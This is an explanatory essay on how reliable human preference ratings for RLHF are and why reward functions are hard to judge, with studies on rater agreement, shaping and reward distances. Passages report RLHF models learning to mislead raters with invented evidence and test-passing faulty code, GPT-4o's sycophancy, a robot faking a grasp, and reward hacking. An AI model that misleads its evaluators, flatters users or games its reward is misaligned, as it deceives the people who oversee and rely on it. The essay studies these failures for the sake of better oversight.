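Her objection could also be that nobody is responsible for the mark. If a teacher gets it wrong, the student can ask for an explanation and the school can hold the teacher responsible. A more accurate program would give fewer students a wrong mark, but those students would still have nobody to ask. The closest evidence comes from two studies by Zhou and colleagues, described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. They may have wanted someone to take responsibility, or just a second chance.

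Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", a hiring process like the one in the Philippines, where recruiters really do make the decisions, would fall outside the rule.

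Article 22 lets people appeal a machine's decision to a person, whereas baseball players can appeal a person's call to a machine. The article doesn't require the person to be a better judge than the machine, and the bail judges and hiring managers who overruled their programs mostly made the results worse. A teacher who hears a student's appeal can explain the mark and take responsibility for it, but may grade less accurately than the machine.

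## How reliable are the human ratings that train reward models?

A rater's mistake can have wider effects than a teacher's wrong decision on an appeal, which affects one student. When a rater picks the worse of two chatbot answers, the mistake becomes part of a reward model's training data, and the model may then score millions of answers that no person reads. Developers can tolerate many such mistakes if they are random, but far fewer if most raters share the same bias.

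### How often do raters agree?

In early work on RLHF, people often disagreed about which of two answers was better, though they agreed more often than the 50% expected by chance. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), reported that its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported that researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time.

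If every pair had one better answer and two equally accurate raters made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would mean about 75%. These are rough estimates because raters can share mistakes and some pairs have no better answer.

More expertise doesn't necessarily produce more agreement. The professionals in the GDPval study agreed 71% of the time.

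Reported agreement is much higher for some recent datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Their agreement score (κ) was 0.89, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones.

But the researchers calculated this figure after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Two of them prefer the first answer, but the researchers would keep only 1, 2 and 3, so the pair would enter the dataset as a unanimous win for the second. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the ratings they kept, not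 how often two raters picked at random would agree.

### Taste, error and having no opinion

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake, for example if one likes detailed answers and the other likes short ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous material, different interpretations or different values. It also cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. If the raters differ in taste, a majority vote picks the more common taste rather than correcting an error.

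Asking the same person twice can separate taste from error, because someone with settled tastes should give similar answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot replies. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

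In 44 of those cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research for answers people give without having an opinion. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and weighed different things each time. For example, someone scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. That reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real preference that hadn't settled.

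This classification depends on how the researchers read each case. PRISM participants also score several models' replies side by side, so someone might reasonably give a greeting a lower score when it appears next to a better one.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of its paired ratings were inconsistent, but this overstates the error, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in meaning and people should have rated them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

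The less consistent raters were also more lenient, scoring requests about 13 points lower for harm on average. The scale may explain part of this link, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

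Asking raters the same question twice can't show whether they interpret it the same way as each other. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, and the developer could mistake their disagreement for a difference in values when clearer instructions would have removed it.

### What voting can repair

When one answer really is better, developers can reduce errors by having several people vote. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

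$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, which is about half as many errors as one rater makes. But if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the developer has paid for two extra ratings that add no information.

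Real raters are probably somewhere in between. They may do well on most pairs but share a weakness on a few, such as those where the wrong answer sounds more expert. For example, if each rater is right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary pairs but only 40% of the time on 20 misleading ones, each is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Number of raters voting | Ordinary pairs right, of 80 | Misleading pairs right, of 20 | Total right, of 100 |
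|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 8.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 7.0 | 84.8 |
| 11 | 80.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 |
| 101 | 80.0 | 0.4 | 80.4 |

A majority vote makes the more common choice win more often, which raises accuracy on ordinary pairs and lowers it on misleading ones. Here, a vote of 101 raters is barely more accurate overall than a single rater, and it is almost always wrong on the misleading pairs, some of which a single rater would have got right.

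### What do raters compare?

To learn a reward from people's choices, developers have to assume something about how people choose. They usually assume that raters are *noisily rational*, meaning that a rater has a reward function in mind and tends to pick the option that scores higher on it. Such a rater makes more mistakes when the scores are close, but has no systematic bias. The Bradley–Terry formula describes such a rater.

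In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that it is too simple to assume people are noisily rational (a Boltzmann distribution is the mathematical form of that assumption). They say that people's feedback depends on their personality and knowledge, the setting, and what they have learned or how tired they have become during the work. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements, but the person who scored one greeting at 10, 50 and 100 is hard to describe as noisily rational.

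Even a noisily rational rater has to compare something. When people watch short clips of a robot or a vehicle, most methods assume they compare *partial return*, the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip departs from the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, it is

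$$\text{regret} = \text{best return from the start} - (\text{reward in the clip} + \text{best return from the end})$$

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from its return, arriving adds 50, and the only coin on the map adds 1. The best return from the start is therefore 50 − 6 = 44. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from the destination and picks up the coin, while in the other it makes three moves towards the destination.

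| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with the coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 9 = 41 | 44 − 39 = 5 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

A rater who compares partial return prefers the van that drove the wrong way, because −2 is better than −3, but a rater who compares regret prefers the van that drove towards its destination, as most people probably would. A program that models the second rater's choice as a comparison of partial return may infer that she dislikes coins.

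Knox and colleagues tested this with a similar delivery game. They taught people the rewards as dollar amounts, had them drive the van, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average penalty of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.69). Neither model predicted people very well, since a penalty of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%. Some of the penalty was unavoidable, however, because people could also say that two clips were equally good.

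The regret model also led to good learned behaviour more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but with plenty of data, both models produced near-optimal driving.

Partial return has another weakness. Suppose a van gets a reward of -1 for every step until it arrives. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so both reward functions fit the preferences equally well. But with the added 2, the van would get 1 per step and maximize its total reward by never arriving.

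Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model works only if the rater understands the environment. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer a clip in which it heads left. A program that assumes she knows the map will infer that she wants the robot on the left for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding the rater's estimate of future reward to the reward in the clip. The program can then learn what she wants separately from what she believes will happen, even when her beliefs are wrong.

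These differences matter much less for ordinary chatbot training, in which a rater usually judges one complete answer with nothing after it. They would matter more if people rated parts of a program's work on a long task before the program had finished.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can also try to get people to rate the way the program assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues randomly assigned people in the delivery game to different screens, training and questions. Everyone learned the same rewards, so any change should come from how people turned those rewards into choices. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

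| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers reworded it slightly, asking which path had better immediate outcomes when they wanted people to consider partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making when they wanted people to consider regret. A developer could therefore get somewhat different data from the same raters by asking which of two answers is "more useful" instead of which is "better".

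Attempts to influence how people judge clips can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question meant to make people consider a clip's outcome significantly increased their attention to the quality of the decisions. Teaching people about regret in one game and testing them in another also failed, probably because calculating regret tired them out. They reported more trouble concentrating.

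Getting people to follow the assumed model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their choices than from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, because it can leave several quite different reward functions consistent with the same choices.

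These groups were small, and the researchers knew the true reward because they had invented it. Chatbot ratings usually can't be checked against a known reward. A company can train its raters until they agree, but the training may only teach them the company's habits. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters from one contractor tended to give strong verdicts, while those from another more often rated answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor may have trained its raters to be decisive, though the two groups also worked on different kinds of prompts.

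### Beliefs about the system being trained

A rater's beliefs about an AI system's abilities may also affect her choices. Suppose a car can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow one further inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver, but a poor one might go over the edge. A rater who prefers the clip of the cliff road may be training a car to take a route it can't handle.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's ratings. Some participants watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one clip showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving.

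People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. After excluding over 40% of the 259 participants in quality checks, the researchers analyzed 46 people per group, using only answers that people were extremely confident about. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs can affect ratings, but weak evidence about how large the effect usually is.

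Preferring the cautious clip is sensible if the car really does drive badly, so this effect isn't simply bias. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that when an agent often made random moves, raters who assumed it was perfect trained it to walk too close to a cliff. But when the agent made few random moves, raters who assumed it was perfect got better results than raters who knew its true error rate.

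People can also answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have.

### Mistakes that raters share

Training can exploit mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. One of the common errors in preference data, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that longer answers tend to look more helpful. An extra paragraph may help a reader, but once a reward model has learned that longer is usually better, the chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers.

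Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more or less assertive styles. Crowd workers noticed fewer of the factual errors in the assertive answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

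Raters can also make mistakes when a video doesn't show what they need to see. *Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. Adding raters wouldn't have corrected this because they would all have seen the same misleading view, though a second camera might have helped.

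In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems with known answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. RLHF made the models no better at the tasks, but people approved their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some answers used invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs passed the tests that people wrote for them.

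The models could have misled people without intending to. Training rewards whatever gets approval, and when correct answers are hard to produce, convincing wrong ones may be easier. The time limit probably made people easier to fool, and raters might have caught more errors with an hour or with another AI system pointing out possible mistakes. But commercial raters also work under time pressure, so the experiment may be close to ordinary practice.

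In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

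Results from OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have provided an independent check, because it measured whether users liked the model, which was partly what the model had been trained for. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't give enough data for outsiders to work out how much the clicks contributed.

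### Can a reward model be better than its raters?

A reward model can be more reliable than the people who trained it because it can combine evidence from thousands of comparisons, even if only one person rated each pair. Similarly, the program that learned only from bail judges' decisions outperformed the judges.

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a different pair of medical answers, one giving a safe drug dose and the other an unsafe one. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the safe answer, about 700 will choose it. A reward model that can recognise a safe dose will fit these choices by scoring safe answers about 0.85 higher than unsafe ones, the gap that corresponds to a 70% probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. It will then rank the safe answer higher in every pair, including the about 300 that the raters got wrong.

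This works because the raters' errors average out. Raters have to choose the correct answer more often than not across similar pairs, and the model has to be able to detect what makes it correct. There is some evidence that real ratings contain this kind of information. A reward model trained on the HelpSteer3 data picked the correct answer 73.7% of the time on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how well individual raters would do on the same questions.

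Now suppose the unsafe answers sound more confident, and each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the unsafe one. The reward model will learn to rank unsafe answers higher, and collecting more ratings will only reinforce that ranking. Two raters would agree on 58% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) whether they tended to choose the safe answer or the unsafe one, so the developer couldn't tell from their agreement whether the model had learned to prefer safe doses or unsafe ones. To find out, she would need some pairs for which she already knew the right answer.

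## Why is a reward function hard to judge by reading it?

A developer can check a reward function by testing it on cases where she knows the right answer or, if it was written by hand, by reading it. Reading it can mislead her because people tend to judge the reward for each situation separately, and are satisfied when good situations score higher than bad ones. A learning system maximises the return, which is the total reward over a whole course of behaviour, and scores that look sensible individually can add up to a total that favours behaviour nobody wants.

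### Food, water and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world adapted from work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

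A good policy is therefore to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back. The designer must choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Suppose she gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. The order looks right. The following rough calculation, which isn't from the paper, puts the food and water six steps apart. An agent that eats gets about ten fed steps before thirst arrives, worth 10. It then walks six steps hungry and thirsty, worth −6, and six steps back hungry but not thirsty, worth 4.8. Its average reward per step is

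$$\frac{10 - 6 + 4.8}{22} = 0.4$$

An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is thirsty at most about a tenth of the time, so its reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 per step. Over 200 steps, it collects about 124, compared with 80 for the agent that eats. Training therefore favours the agent that never eats, even though the other agent is fed for about 91 steps. The calculation overstates the reward from eating, because it ignores the 47% chance that thirst returns during the walk back to the food.

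The designer probably chose 0.8 because she considers being hungry a little worse than being fed. But the agent can collect 0.8 at almost every step without moving, while earning 1 requires long walks. To predict the agent's behaviour, she would have to work out how often each policy can reach each state, which depends on the map. If she lowers the 0.8 to 0.4, the agent should eat when the food and water are three steps apart (the shortest distance on Booth and colleagues' smaller grid), but not when they are nine steps apart (the longest).

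| Reward for hungry but not thirsty | Steps between food and water | Average reward, eating | Average reward, staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Real designers make the same mistake. One of the reinforcement learning experts in the study reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, next best to be hungry but not thirsty, and worst to be both. The expert set the rewards accordingly, but the best policy under those rewards was to drink forever. Another expert's function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

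Readers can catch some bad functions. A function that scores being hungry but not thirsty at least as high as both fed states gives the agent no reason to eat. Booth and colleagues excluded such functions from their computer experiments without testing them. But the function with 0.8 would pass this check. A good function can also look wrong. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found for a version of this world gives 1 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The agent can't choose to be thirsty and can get these rewards only by eating, but a reader might think the function encourages thirst.

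The return also determines which risks are worth taking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked, even though the penalty for crashing looks severe. With these numbers, driving is better than parking at any crash rate below one in six.

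In a world as small as Hungry-Thirsty, a computer can find the best policy for a reward function almost exactly. Booth and colleagues did this for all 12 placements of food and water, then checked whether the agent spent as much time fed as it would with a reward of 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise. This is a much better check than reading the reward function, but it requires a world simple enough to solve and a task metric researchers already trust.

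Even if a reward function has the right best policy, agents trained on it may not learn that policy well. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors. The functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In an extreme case that they selected for its large gap, agents trained on the same function were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 with 0.99. The function's four numbers were the same in both cases, so reading them alone would not reveal the difference.

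### Different numbers, same behaviour

Two reward functions can also look very different and lead to the same behaviour. The delivery van from the preference experiments loses 1 for each move and gains 50 on arrival. A designer who wants it to learn faster might give it 0 for each move towards the destination and −2 for each move away, still with 50 on arrival. If the van starts six moves away, every route that reaches the destination scores exactly 6 more under the second function than under the first, so both functions rank the routes in the same order.

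| Route | Return, original reward | Return, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there, 6 moves | 44 | 50 |
| 3 moves away, then 9 moves there | 38 | 44 |

Both routes gain exactly 6, so the better route is still better by the same amount. The new reward is an example of *potential-based shaping*, in which the designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

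$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. For the van, the potential is minus the number of moves left, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). In general, over T steps, the new return is

$$G' = G + [\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the task goes on indefinitely and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, the last term doesn't shrink, and the shaping is safe only if the potential is the same wherever the task can end. The van example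 meets this condition because the van always ends at its destination.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies, and that any other addition to the reward can change the best policies in some environment. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides of the same name illustrate this with a bicycle moving along a line of states to a goal. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If she also subtracts 3 for each move away, the same loop earns −2, as it did before she changed anything. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away rode in circles around its starting point.

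Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, because it multiplies every return by that number. So a reward of 0 for moves towards the destination, −4 for moves away and 100 on arrival gives the van the same task as the original. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, with discounting, but in a task that ends on arrival it can make the van avoid arriving, as in the earlier example where the van got an extra 2 per step.

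If the environment involves chance, two reward functions can also be equivalent because their rewards have the same average. Suppose a move succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other through shaping, positive rescaling and changes of this kind. Someone comparing two functions by eye would have to notice all three kinds of change at once.

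### Reward models that nobody can read

With a learned reward model, the reader doesn't have even four numbers to think about, so developers usually test the model on examples kept out of its training data. A low error on these examples is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 kinds of answer, and no answer deserves more than 1. Its scores are off by 0.1 on 999 of them. The remaining kind, which raters have almost never seen, deserves −2 but gets 3. The average error is only about 0.105, and a test set may not include the rare kind at all. But training pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, so it will learn to write the rare kind. Those answers are 3 points worse than the best answer, a gap nearly 30 times the average error. The test measures accuracy on answers like those in the data, but training changes which answers the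 chatbot writes.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that, in a simplified version of RLHF, the estimated reward gets closer to the true one as raters make more comparisons. This holds when the measure of error gives most weight to the differences that the data cover well. But in an example with four possible answers, a policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward on average, however many comparisons the developers collect.

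In the same example, a more cautious method works. It lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly, and the shortfall shrinks as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues see this as a reason for the penalty that developers impose when a chatbot drifts too far from its starting model, since the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to those that raters have seen. The theorem shows that a reward model with low error can still lead to a poor policy, but not how often this happens with real reward models, which are far more complicated.

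Watching a trained agent doesn't settle whether its reward model is sound either. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents and reward models together, using simulated raters whose true reward was known. They then froze each reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In a task with a simulated running robot, giving the first agent more practice between rounds of labelling made it run better but made the new agent run worse. The researchers suspect that the raters were comparing mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about an untrained agent's clumsy movements.

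A second task had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the reward models had little data from the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it very high scores by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, because separate models rarely make the same accidental error in the same place. These were small simulations, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work at a larger scale.

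Even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can train a chatbot slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, again in a simplified setting, that a more accurate reward model can train a chatbot much more slowly than a less accurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot currently writes. If good answers get 0.51 and bad ones 0.50, the order is right, but the gap is too small for fast learning. Multiplying every score by ten would widen the gap, but if developers also use a drift penalty, it would have the same effect on the best policy as making that penalty ten times smaller.

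### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Since reading is unreliable and training a policy takes a lot of computation, researchers have looked for ways to compare reward functions directly. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't reliably show whether they favor the same policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves the best policies the same. If the reward is instead divided by 1,000, the result is numerically very close to its own negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

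Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to deal with this. It first removes any shaping. For each move, it subtracts the average reward for moves from the starting state and adds the discounted average for moves from the next state, then corrects for any constant. If a designer had raised the starting state's potential by 5, the reward for the move would be 5 lower, but so would the average that EPIC subtracts, so the change cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

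$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It is a *pseudometric*, which can be zero for two functions that assign different rewards (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). The van's original and shaped rewards would therefore count as the same.

EPIC can also distinguish rewards that look the same in practice. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for an agent on a grid with a cliff. Both lead to the same route if the agent always moves where it intends to, but if it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. Someone who only watched the agent where it never slips would think the rewards were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

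In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues measured how far several rewards were from the correct one, then trained new agents on them. They measured each distance on random moves, on an expert agent's moves and on a mixture of the two. The table shows the results for the random and mixed moves. An agent trained on the correct reward had a return of −5.2 (higher is better).

| Reward used in training | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Agent's return |
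|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance from the correct reward corresponded to a good agent. Mirage, the exception, matches the correct reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The random agent rarely reached that spot, so the distance computed from its moves was smaller for Mirage than for any of the learned rewards. The distance computed from the mixed moves revealed the flaw. A distance is therefore only as informative as the sample of moves used to compute it, a weakness it shares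 with test sets.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. But the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical size of a reward, so only a very small distance guarantees a small loss.

Researchers have since proposed measures to fix EPIC's faults. EPIC removes shaping by using the rewards of moves that may be impossible, such as a jump across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward model can be badly wrong about these moves because they lie outside its training data, and proposes a distance called DARD that takes account of how the environment works. Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, STARC, that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies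 in the same order. Using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they tested how well each measure correlated with the return lost by using the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. But when they estimated STARC from samples in a robot-arm task, the distance between two equivalent rewards came out at about 0.9 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, so they were useful for comparisons but not as absolute measures.

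All of these measures need two reward functions. To check whether a learned reward is correct, a developer has to compare it with one she already knows is correct, and if she had that, she could usually train on it instead. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods or from different data, on the theory that the largest group is most likely to be right. But reward models trained on ratings from people with the same bias could form a large group and all be wrong.

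Muslimani and colleagues replace the correct reward with a person's judgement of whole trajectories. Someone ranks several courses of behaviour, and their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the ranking matches the order of the returns. If there are no ties, it is

$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3 gets a score of (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Shaping and positive rescaling don't change the score in tasks that never end, as long as all trajectories start under the same conditions.

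This would have helped the designer who gave 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty. She would only have had to rank 200 steps of eating and fetching water above 200 steps of standing at the water. Their returns, 80 and 124 respectively, would have shown that her reward function ranked them the other way. But if every trajectory she ranked had come from an agent that ate, the reward function might have matched her ranking perfectly.

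## How well do people write, read and choose reward functions?

When trained people write reward functions, they make the same mistake as the hypothetical designer who gave 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty. Researchers have also tested whether people can predict what an agent will do under a given reward function, and whether they can pick the better of two reward functions.

### Experts with an hour and four numbers

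For their study of the food-and-water world, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here means someone with solid training but not necessarily years of practice.

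Each person had an hour and received $40. They chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, then trained an agent, looked at the results and tried again. They talked through their reasoning as they worked and had to train at least three agents. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. Anyone whose agent finished in the top ten for time spent fed received an extra $10. The first 12 people struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

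A reward function had to work wherever the food and water were placed, so the researchers checked the best policy under each submitted function for every placement.

| Grid | Experts | Worked with food and water in neighbouring corners | Worked with them in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 | 14 |

Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, and five of these functions failed even in the easier placements.

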